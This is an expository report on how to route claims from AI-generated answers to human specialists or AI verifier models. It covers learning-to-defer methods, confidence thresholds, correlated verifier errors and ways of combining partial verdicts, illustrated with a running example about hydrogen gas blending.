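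Removing the limit on probabilities would have made little difference to reviewers' expertise at either venue. Randomisation therefore seems to reduce expertise less than the drop in total affinity suggests, perhaps because small differences in affinity scores are often wrong. But this finding relies on reviewers' opinions of their own expertise. A claim-routing system could apply the same weighting to claims whose answers are known to estimate which policy would produce the most correct verdicts.

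### What a specialist adds

Matching claims to experts is worthwhile only if the right expert improves the review. The best evidence comes from randomised trials at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal that normally sends each paper to two clinical reviewers. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly divided 129 papers into four groups. The first group had only the usual two reviewers, and the second also had a statistical reviewer. In the third, the journal suggested that the clinical reviewers use a checklist of what a paper should report. The fourth had both the statistical reviewer and the checklist.

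Two evaluators scored each paper before review and after revision, without knowing which group it was in. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 36 to 180. The 115 papers in the main analysis averaged 84.5 before review.

| Reviewers | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Without a statistical reviewer (two groups) | 4.5 and 4.7 points |
| With a statistical reviewer (two groups) | 9.1 and 11.3 points |

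Adding the statistical reviewer raised papers' scores by an estimated 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Papers with one improved about twice as much as papers without, although the gain is modest on a scale that spans 144 points. The largest improvements were in the quantitative methods, the clarity of the results and the description of the study's design, where a statistician's knowledge should help.

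The checklist had an estimated effect of 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The journal only suggested using it and did not ask whether reviewers had done so, so this is a weak test of detailed guidance. Still, the result suggests that a claim-routing system can't replace a statistician by giving a clinician a checklist.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined part of this trial with an earlier one at the same journal. Across 105 papers, adding a statistical reviewer improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). The earlier trial adds limited support because it analysed only 43 of the 82 papers it randomised. In the trials that Bruce and colleagues examined, training reviewers did not improve their reports.

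These trials have two weaknesses as evidence for claim review. The papers with a statistical reviewer had three reviewers instead of two, so some of the benefit may come from the extra reader rather than the statistical expertise. The second weakness is that the scale measures how well a paper reports its research, and a paper can describe its methods clearly and still reach a false conclusion. A more direct trial would give every claim the same number of reviewers, vary only their expertise, and count how many known errors the reviewers find.

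### The cost of reading the context again

The reviewers in those trials read whole papers. If a system splits an answer among several people, each of them has to read enough of the question, the answer and the supporting documents to understand their own part. A simple formula for the total time is:

total time = reviews per claim × (groups of claims × time to read the context + claims × time to judge one claim)

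Suppose the context of the hydrogen answer takes 10 minutes to read, each of the five claims takes 5 minutes to judge, and each claim gets one review:

| How the system divides the claims | Reading | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers with one claim each | 50 minutes | 25 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Three reviewers: pipes; rules; combustion and the two emissions claims | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
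| One reviewer with all five claims | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |

The difference grows with longer answers. Suppose a report takes 30 minutes to read and contains 20 claims that each take 5 minutes to check. Sending each claim to a different person takes 700 minutes of reviewer time, because all 20 people have to read the report. Dividing the claims among four people takes 220 minutes.

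One reviewer is always the cheapest option in this formula, because it assumes that everybody judges every claim equally fast and equally well. In practice, a claim should join another reviewer's group only if:

reading time saved > extra judging time + (loss of accuracy × cost of a wrong verdict)

The reviewer of the emissions claims can judge the claim that burning hydrogen emits no CO2 almost as accurately as a chemist, so adding it to their group saves 10 minutes with almost no loss of accuracy. But the claim about the rules should go to a lawyer if the lawyer would be right 90% of the time and the pipeline engineer 60%, and a wrong verdict is as bad as losing an hour of work. Giving that claim to the engineer would save 10 minutes but lose an expected 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes through extra errors. A wrong verdict on gas safety could do far more harm than losing an hour of work, which makes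 the case for a specialist stronger.

The standard assignment formula can't represent the time saved by grouping claims, because it scores each reviewer-claim pair separately. The simplest solution is to group the claims first, then assign each group as a single item. Groups can also overlap so that more than one reviewer sees how two claims fit together, though this takes some extra judging time.

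### When there are too few reviewers

No assignment method can give every claim the reviews it needs if the total number of reviews required (claims × reviews per claim) is greater than the number the reviewers can do (reviewers × maximum load per reviewer).

AI is already putting this kind of pressure on academic peer review. The two previous editions of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, each drew about 800 submissions, according to the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665, although the conference had limited each author to five. If every paper needed three reviews and every reviewer could take six papers, a typical load in computer science, the conference would need 833 reviewers instead of 400. Specialists take years to train, so their number can't double that quickly.

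Claim review could need far more people. A thousand AI answers with 20 claims each would require 20,000 verdicts, even with one review per claim. An expert who gave 40 verdicts a day would need 500 days to finish.

Some of this work doesn't need a senior expert. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study in which early-career researchers used an online tool to check reports of randomised medical trials for missing or unclear information. After training, they detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The paper proposes that they check submissions before senior reviewers see them, although this two-step process still needs testing. For the hydrogen answer, junior reviewers could check the two low-difficulty claims, about combustion and the town's current emissions, and specialists could check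 the rest.

If there are still too few specialists, the system has to leave some claims unreviewed. It should choose them openly and mark them as unchecked in the result. Raising everyone's maximum load instead would give reviewers less time for each claim, even if every claim appears to be covered.

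## When a claim goes to an AI verifier and when to a person

A verifier model can judge a claim in seconds at little cost, so a system that has both verifier models and human experts should save the experts for claims where they make enough difference. Asking an expert is worthwhile if:

(expert's accuracy − verifier's accuracy) × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of asking

Suppose a verifier model is right about 92% of claims of a certain kind, an expert is right about 97%, and an expert's check costs $60. If a wrong verdict costs $2,000, the check saves 0.05 × $2,000 = $100 on average, so it is worth paying for. If a wrong verdict costs $1,000, the check saves only $50 on average, so the system should accept the verifier's verdict. The check breaks even when a wrong verdict costs $1,200.

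These averages can mislead, because accuracy varies from claim to claim. An expert would add almost nothing on the claim that burning hydrogen emits no CO2. The claim about the town's pipes may depend on records that the verifier doesn't have, and a mistake could cause a gas leak, so there is a strong case for sending it to an engineer. The fifth claim, that the blend cuts emissions by 20%, is the hardest to route because a verifier may give a wrong verdict with high confidence.

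### Learning when to defer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a program to decide, case by case, whether to use a model's answer or ask an expert. The program learns from past cases with known answers. In the version with several experts, its loss on each case is:

- 1 if it uses the model's answer and that answer is wrong, or 0 if the answer is right
- c(j) if it asks expert j, where c(j) can include both the expert's errors and the price of asking

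In the example with a $2,000 error, the $60 fee is 0.03 of the cost of the error. The expected loss is 0.08 with the verifier and 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 with the expert, so the program should ask the expert. With a $1,000 error, the fee is 0.06 of the cost and the expected loss with the expert is 0.09, so the program should use the verifier.

This loss is hard to minimise directly. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. But this loss changes only when a decision flips from one option to another, so most small steps leave it unchanged and give no indication of which direction would lower it. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a substitute that changes smoothly.

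The usual surrogate puts all the possible answers and all the experts in one list. The program gives every option a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss is then:

surrogate loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − Σ over experts who were right log(share of that expert)

This raises the shares of the correct answer and of every expert who gave it. The program chooses the option with the largest share.

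A low surrogate loss is useful only if it leads to good decisions. Researchers have studied three guarantees of this:

- **Bayes consistency:** as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the real loss does too. This assumes that the program can represent any decision rule at all.
- **Realisable H-consistency:** H is the set of rules that the program can actually represent. If one of them makes no errors, minimising the surrogate finds a rule that makes no errors.
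- **An H-consistency bound:** a limit on how far the real loss can be from the best in H, based on how far the surrogate loss is from its own best. This holds even when training stops short of the minimum.

Earlier surrogates for several experts had the first and third guarantees but lacked the second. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) found a surrogate with all three for training the model and the deferral rule together. They also found such surrogates for a model that is already trained, although the proofs need extra assumptions when there are more than two experts. The already-trained case is closer to claim review, because a developer will often use a verifier model that it cannot retrain. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes the 2025 analysis as the most general of its kind that its authors know of.

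Even with these guarantees, a program may learn poorly from a limited number of examples, and learning well becomes harder as the pool of experts grows.

### Why more experts can make learning harder

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts often makes deferral systems perform worse, although a perfect system should never be affected this way because it can ignore anyone who doesn't help. In one experiment, a model classified photographs and could defer to simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on five species, 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. The system's overall accuracy fell as the researchers added experts with new specialities.

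The cause is the single list of options. Because all the shares must add up to 1, every expert who is often right takes some of the total away from the possible answers. The share that training aims to give each answer is:

share of an answer = probability that it is correct ÷ (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies)

Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true and a 20% chance of being false, and every expert is 90% accurate. With one expert, the shares for "true" and "false" are 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 and 0.2/1.9 = 0.11. With ten experts, they are 0.08 and 0.02. The share for "true" is still larger, but the gap is so small that a model trained on limited data can easily get the order wrong. Machine learning researchers call this underfitting, because the model fails to learn a pattern in the data.

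Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"). For each training example, it rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right. This replaces the sum of accuracies in the formula with the probability that at least one expert is right, which cannot exceed 1.

| Experts, each 90% accurate | Gap between "true" and "false" with the usual loss | Gap with PiCCE |
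|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The PiCCE column assumes that the experts' errors are independent, but the gap would be at least 0.30 even if they weren't. Liu and colleagues also proved that PiCCE leads to the best possible decisions if, for every case, one expert adds more than any other to whatever group they join.

They tested it with simulated experts and with real people's answers on two image datasets, MiceBone and Chaoyang. The table gives the system's error rate for the smallest and largest pools, using the surrogate described above.

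| Images | Number of experts | Error with the usual loss | Error with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, with simulated experts | 4 → 20 | 42.7% → 48.0% | 42.1% → 41.3% |
| MiceBone, with human experts | 2 → 8 | 15.2% → 16.7% | 15.2% → 13.4% |
| Chaoyang, with human experts | 2 → 8 | 1.3% → 3.4% | 1.2% → 2.0% |

PiCCE did not prevent the rise in errors on Chaoyang, but it made it smaller.

When several experts are right, PiCCE also lowers the scores of all but the one it picks, as Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. Suppose a gas engineer and an emissions accountant both judge many routine claims correctly, and the engineer starts with a slightly higher score. The engineer's score then tends to rise and the accountant's to fall, even though the accountant made no mistakes. As a result, the system may learn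 not to send claims to the accountant, even those that need the accountant's expertise.

Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by giving up the single list. One part of their program estimates the probability of each answer, and a separate part for each expert estimates the probability that the expert is right. Experts no longer compete for shares, so one person's success can't lower another's score. In simulations, the method continued to use rare specialists. On a dataset of clothing images, it beat the usual loss in all 36 matched comparisons. Nobody has tested either method on experts who judge claims from AI answers, but separate estimates seem the safer choice for a pool that includes rare specialists.

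### Experts who are busy or unavailable

The methods above normally learn from examples that every expert has answered. A claim-review system would rarely have such data, because it pays for only one or two opinions per claim and its reviewers change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these conditions. The method chooses only among currently available experts, learns only whether the chosen option was right, and occasionally picks an option at random to learn more about it.

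They measured its performance by regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Under certain assumptions, total regret after T decisions grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the upper bound on average regret per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). Cutting that bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many decisions. The guarantee improves under a further condition, but a small system could still take a long time to learn which reviewers to rely on.

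Experts can also have a backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a system that either accepts a language model's answer or adds the question to a queue for experts. The best policy defers when:

expected cost of an error > cost of the review + extra waiting cost from a longer queue

The waiting cost includes delays to questions that arrive later. In the example with the $2,000 error, the expert's check has an expected benefit of $40 after the fee. If adding the claim to the expert's queue would cause more than $40 of delay, the system should keep the AI verifier's verdict, even though the expert is more accurate. Whether the same claim goes to a person could therefore depend on how busy the queue is.

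The system also has to estimate how accurate the model is, and it gets the correct answer only for questions it sends to experts. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at a certain confidence level, but the first three answers that experts check happen to be correct. If the system relies only on this record, it will estimate 100% accuracy, stop sending questions at that level to experts, and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

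Saketos and colleagues avoid the trap with an algorithm, KL-PBD, that uses the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the record. If the system expects 100,000 questions, its estimate after three correct answers out of three is only about 1%. The estimate reaches 69% after almost 40 correct answers in a row, and that is roughly the highest accuracy at which deferring was ever worthwhile in their main experiments. Saketos and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better over the long run. A less cautious version did better in practice, with as little as a quarter of the regret.

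The experiments had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence score. On two sets of mathematics questions, the score was informative about accuracy. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy barely varied with the score unless all 20 answers agreed, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A system that took the scores at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of the less cautious algorithm on these medical questions.

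The analysis assumes that experts are always right, which would make deferral look better than it is. But any system that checks only low-confidence claims can still fall into the trap. One simple protection is to send experts a small random sample of the claims the verifier was confident about.

### Dividing claims by the model's confidence

Two studies have tested whether people and models together can outperform either alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models checked for accuracy. An AI verifier split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

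The AI verifier was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the verifier's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

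They then gave different groups of people different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only one of the nine kinds of help significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3%. It showed people the verifier's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict.

Showing people the verifier's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to about 85% when the verifier was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than with no help, which cancelled out the benefit. Showing only the quotations raised accuracy to 79% when the verifier was right and did not lower it when the verifier was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, had no clear effect. When several people with access to the quotations voted on each low-confidence sentence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

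The quotations no longer helped in a later round, when the participants had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the verifier's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning now made people less accurate. People who run a claim-review system should therefore keep testing what it shows reviewers, especially if the reviewers are specialists who start with more skill.

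*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, tests a similar approach on a wider range of questions, including science, long documents and deception detection. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of dividing the questions between them by confidence was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone, which could easily be due to chance.

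Consulting people could add little, because they were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Their lead over the model was less than one question out of 122. The improvement came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who mainly copy a model's correct answers add little as independent reviewers.

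In another condition, the model broke each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered the ones on which it had low confidence. This helped with some questions, such as those about long documents, but the final answers on the deception tasks were all wrong. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model wrote subquestions about gardening and none about deception.

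The two studies suggest that dividing claims by confidence works only if low confidence reliably indicates errors and people do better than the model on the claims they receive. Neither study recruited specialists. A lawyer may improve on a verifier's verdict about gas rules far more than an online worker can, but the developer would have to measure this for each field. With newer verifier models, people without specialist knowledge will probably be able to help with fewer claims.

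### How accurate verifiers are in different fields

Published accuracy figures are hard to compare across fields. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) points out that fields differ in what counts as a scientific fact and in how much good evidence is available to check it. Accuracy also varies within a field. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with those of human experts. In law, the best score in the main comparison was 86.5% on one task and 47.5% on another. Those models are now old, but a single accuracy figure for law would still hide such differences between tasks.

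Some of the most detailed recent results come from finance, where *FinVerify* (2026) compares a specialised verifier with a general language model acting as a judge. Both could decline to give a verdict. The table lists FinVerify's number first and the general judge's second.

| Test | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No verdict | Accuracy when giving a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
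| Agent Finance Reasoning (357 answers) | 21 / 120 | 65 / 12 | 67 / 1 | 70% / 63% |
| FinQA (600) | 49 / 26 | 46 / 333 | 83 / 24 | 82% / 38% |
| TAT-QA (600) | 43 / 15 | 13 / 338 | 39 / 5 | 90% / 41% |
| FinanceBench (67) | 4 / 10 | 6 / 22 | 17 / 0 | 80% / 52% |
| XBRL company filings (600) | 1 / 4 | 17 / 247 | 4 / 3 | 97% / 58% |

FinVerify was more accurate than the general judge on every test, but on FinQA and TAT-QA the general judge accepted fewer wrong answers because it rejected most answers, including most of the correct ones. The general judge could be preferable when a wrong approval would do serious harm and experts have time to review the rejected answers, but it would waste their time when experts are scarce. The rule at the start of this section should therefore weigh wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

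Another option is a verifier that accepts only what it can establish with near certainty and leaves the rest to people. *VeriFin* (2026) reports that, across 18 combinations of financial datasets and answering models, none of the accepted answers that could be assessed was wrong. This is weaker evidence for the combinations with few accepted answers. In two combinations, VeriFin accepted only ten correct answers, so its true precision there could be as low as 69%. In the largest, it accepted 560, which puts the precision above 99%.

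The evidence is thinner in other fields. *M2-Verify* (2026) found uneven scores across the sciences, but it tested older models such as GPT-4o-mini. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models judged 100 outputs from biomedical claim checkers, weighted toward difficult cases. One of the language models rarely agreed with either student on the verdicts. A developer who chose that model without comparing it to human judges would not have known about the disagreement.

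### Choosing among many verifier models

If developers build verifier models for many narrow fields, a system will have to search for the right one, much as it searches for human experts. The TREC conference tested this kind of search in its 2025 Million LLM track (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track*). Thousands of specialised models do not yet exist, so the organisers simulated 1,131 of them. All used the same language model, but each could search only its own collection of web pages, which made one an expert in film, for example, and another in finance.

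Participants received the simulated experts' answers to about 15,000 questions, but no descriptions of what each expert knew. For each new question, their software had to rank all 1,131 experts by how well they would answer it. Six teams submitted 19 sets of rankings. The best set scored 0.174 on nDCG@10, which is 1 if the best experts fill the top ten places in the right order.

Several teams adapted methods for finding human experts to AI models. One team compared using a single profile of each model with searching its individual answers, and the search worked better. In early tests of expert finding, the document model similarly outperformed the profile model. Most of the top systems did not train on the 342 practice questions.

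Choosing a model may still be workable despite the low scores, because assessors deliberately wrote questions that general models answered badly, and only 16 of the questions had a relevant answer from any simulated expert. GPT-5 judged the answers against reference answers, and no humans rated the experts. The ranking of the teams is also uncertain with so few questions. A claim-review system with only a dozen verifiers could skip the search and test them all on claims with known answers.

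A system can also save money by not calling a verifier when the result is obvious. *CoVeR* (Roh and Han, 2026) studied search software that calls a verifier after each search to check whether it has enough evidence. The method first measures how similar the retrieved sentences are to the claims that need support. If any claim has no similar sentence, the software searches again without calling the verifier. This avoided 62% to 68% of verifier calls on two sets of questions and changed the accuracy of the final answers by at most 0.3 percentage points.

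The similarity score could not replace the verifier, because a sentence can closely resemble a claim without supporting it. An article about hydrogen blends and emissions would closely match the fifth hydrogen claim even if it contradicted the 20% figure. A check like this takes little compute and can show that evidence is missing, but a verifier or a person still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

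### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Asking several verifier models costs less than asking an expert, and it would work very well if their errors were independent. Two verifiers that are each wrong 8% of the time would then both be wrong on about 0.6% of claims.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this assumption with nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking a claim against a source. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

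effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 models and an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. If the errors of the two verifiers in the example, each wrong 8% of the time, had a correlation of 0.391, both would be wrong on about 3.5% of claims, more than five times the rate for independent errors.

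The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

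Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work also suggests that models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three stronger language models matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. The reference labels may be wrong in some of these cases, but none of the juries in the study clearly beat its best member.

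Letting models discuss a case does not fully solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues had three models compare their reasons and revise their labels, which gave better results than a simple vote. But one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its initial label even when another model had the right one. And if all three started with the wrong label, none had a correct one for the others to adopt.

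Agreement between verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, particularly when they all rely on what they learned in training. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates how often a panel's members accept the same false claims. When the risk of these shared errors is high, it also checks the claims the panel accepted against outside evidence.

For the fifth hydrogen claim, three language models could all approve the 20% cut because each checks the same simple percentage. Adding a program that calculates the energy in each gas, or an engineer who has not seen the other verdicts, would help more than adding a fourth language model.

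## What partial verdicts establish and how they are combined

A reviewer who receives one claim from a larger answer often can't reply with a plain "true" or "false". The claim may depend on facts from another field, or the reviewer may know only that one of several possible answers is wrong. Forcing a yes or no would lose this information, so a system should accept at least five kinds of verdict:

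| Verdict | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| True | A chemist confirms that burning hydrogen emits no CO2 | The claim can support a conclusion, if the reviewer is reliable |
| False | A statistician finds that the town's heating emits 90,000 tonnes a year, not 100,000 | Conclusions that rest on the claim lose its support, but may still be true |
| Cannot judge | An engineer has no records of the town's older pipes | Nothing about the claim, which needs more evidence or another reviewer |
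| True on a condition | An accountant says the blend cuts emissions by 20% if, and only if, hydrogen supplies 20% of the heat | How the claim depends on the condition, which somebody still has to check |
| Not this option | A cardiologist says that a patient does not have heart disease | One possibility is wrong |

Conditional verdicts are especially useful for claims that span several fields. The accountant may not know how much of the heat comes from hydrogen, but a gas engineer does. If the system turns the accountant's condition into a new claim and sends it to the engineer, the engineer will reject it, because a fifth of the gas by volume supplies much less than a fifth of the heat. Together, the two verdicts show that the fifth hydrogen claim is false, even if neither person could have shown it alone. If the system recorded the accountant's reply as "true", it would miss the error.

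A reviewer who can decline to judge should be scored on the claims they judge, not on all the claims they receive. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 claims. One judges all of them and gets 10 wrong, while the other judges only 50 and also gets 10 wrong. Both made errors on 10% of the claims they received, but the second was wrong on 20% of the claims they judged. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that, because anyone can see whether an AI model has answered or declined, its accuracy when it answers is more useful than the combined probability that it answers and is wrong. A claim-review system should also record how often each reviewer declines, or reviewers could improve their scores by judging only easy claims.

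### Measuring accuracy from "not this option"

Yin and colleagues developed a way to measure an AI model's accuracy from complementary labels, which are verdicts that rule out one option. It applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option falls in a different specialist's field, such as a list of diagnoses from different branches of medicine. For each question, the system picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" gives a complementary label.

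The method's main assumption is that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one the specialist rules out, and the random choice ensures this. Asking people to rule out the most tempting wrong option, for example, would bias the result.

Let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy, and q the share of questions with a complementary label on which the model avoided the ruled-out option. A model that answers correctly always avoids it. A model that answers wrongly has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it avoids the ruled-out one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). This gives:

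q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The correction matters because a model that guessed at random would avoid one wrong option 75% of the time.

The estimator is right on average, but it varies more than an estimate from the same number of complete labels, which give the correct answer. To be equally precise, it needs this many times as many labels:

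1 + (K − 2)/A

In the example, this is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9. A developer who would otherwise need 100 complete labels therefore needs about 386 complementary ones.

The procedure also produces some complete labels. If the system asks one specialist about each of 400 four-option questions, about 100 answers will be "yes", which gives a complete label, and about 300 will be "no", which gives a complementary label. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points for the estimate from the complete labels and 5.2 for the estimate from the complementary labels. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the less variable one. This lowers the standard error to 3.4 points, about the same as with 178 complete labels, which is useful if nobody can answer the full questions.

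On four standard benchmarks, the combined estimate differed from the model's accuracy on the full dataset by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 points for a few hundred complete labels alone. Complementary labels alone did poorly when questions had many options. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, three estimates from 300 labels each had a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

The problem was worse on EDINET-Bench, where a model sorts Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. Each industry stands for an analyst who knows only that sector. On the original set of 496 reports, complementary labels alone put the model's accuracy at 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. This estimate was almost useless because, according to the formula, the method needs 71 times as many complementary labels as complete ones when there are 16 options and accuracy is about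 20%. An extended set of 3,269 reports reduced the standard deviation to 5.9 points, and combining the complementary labels with complete ones reduced it to 2.6 points.

No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the datasets' known answers, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists will sometimes reject the right option. If they rejected it one time in ten in the four-option example, there would be about 10 mistaken rejections in addition to the 300 correct ones, and the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 64%. Yin and colleagues also mention the problems of biased or uncertain answers and overlapping fields, and point to variants of complementary labels that could handle some of them.

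The method also has each specialist consider the whole question instead of splitting an answer into claims, and the options have to match the specialists' fields. Some open questions can take this form. For example, engineers looking for a software fault can each confirm that it isn't in their own component. The hydrogen question doesn't easily fit, because nobody specializes in 20% cuts or 10% cuts.

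The result is an average over many questions. It can help a developer compare models, and Yin and colleagues also used it to choose better workflows for AI agents, but it doesn't show whether any particular answer is right. To confirm one of K diagnoses by elimination, K − 1 specialists would each have to rule out a different option, and the list would have to be certain to include the right one.

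### Weighting reviewers by their reliability

When several people judge the same claim, a majority vote treats them all as equally reliable. Suppose a specialist who is right 90% of the time says that a claim is false, and five generalists who are each right 60% of the time say it is true. The claim was as likely to be true as false before the review, and the reviewers' errors are independent. Bayes' rule then gives:

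odds that the claim is true = (0.6/0.4)⁵ × (0.1/0.9) = 7.59 × 0.11 = 0.84

The claim has a 46% probability of being true, so it is slightly more likely to be false, even though the reviewers approved it by five votes to one. Approval from a sixth generalist would raise the probability to 56%.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If 95% of similar claims are true, the odds before the review are 19 to 1, and the final probability rises to 94%. Even if the specialist were the only reviewer and judged the claim false, it would still be 68% likely to be true, so it makes sense to ask for a second opinion before rejecting it. But the 95% has to come from claims of similar difficulty, because a model that is usually right about simple facts may often be wrong about conclusions that combine several fields.

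The generalists may also share mistakes. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the language models Kohli tested, their five votes would provide only about as much evidence as two independent votes. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false before the review, it would then be about 20% likely to be true.

If there are no claims with known answers to test reviewers on, a system can estimate the reviewers' reliability with a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each claim as correct, and estimates how often each reviewer approves true claims and how often they approve false ones. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

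Keeping separate approval rates for true and false claims accounts for each reviewer's leniency. If a reviewer approves 98% of true claims and 70% of false ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.4, but their rejection divides the odds by 15.

Reliability also varies by field, so DOCS, the crowdsourcing system that describes tasks with domain vectors, estimates each worker's reliability separately for each field. A lawyer's verdict then counts for a lot on gas rules and little on combustion. The drawback is that each estimate relies on fewer verdicts. *AGORA* (2026) addresses a similar shortage of data for AI judges that rate text on several qualities. It uses evidence about one quality to inform the estimates for others. Dawid and Skene's method needed several times as many items to match its accuracy.

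Neither method can correct an error that all the judges share, because both learn from the judges' own verdicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that classical methods like Dawid and Skene's assume that reviewers make independent errors on claims with the same true answer, which may not be true of language models. Suppose three verifier models all confuse volume with energy and approve a series of false claims about hydrogen, while an engineer rejects them. The method would start by treating the models as correct, so it would rate the engineer as unreliable and give the engineer's objections less weight on later claims. Including claims with known answers would prevent this if some of them tested the shared mistake.

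### From claims to the whole answer

The strictest rule accepts an answer only if every claim in it is true. If an answer has 20 claims, each is 95% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are true is:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

To be 90% sure of the whole answer, the system would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

Claims from the same answer are rarely independent. If 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true, all come from one handbook, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the probability that they are all true could be close to 95%. If there is always exactly one error, equally likely to be in any of the 20 claims, that probability is zero. The 95% figures alone are consistent with any probability from zero to 95%.

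The product rule also has a version that does not assume independence:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A is true)

For a longer list, each claim's probability assumes that all the earlier claims are true. Reviewers can provide these probabilities by giving conditional verdicts. If an engineer is 90% sure that the pipes tolerate the blend, and a lawyer is 80% sure that the rules allow the blend in pipes that tolerate it, the probability that both claims are true is 72%, even if the legal answer depends on the engineering one.

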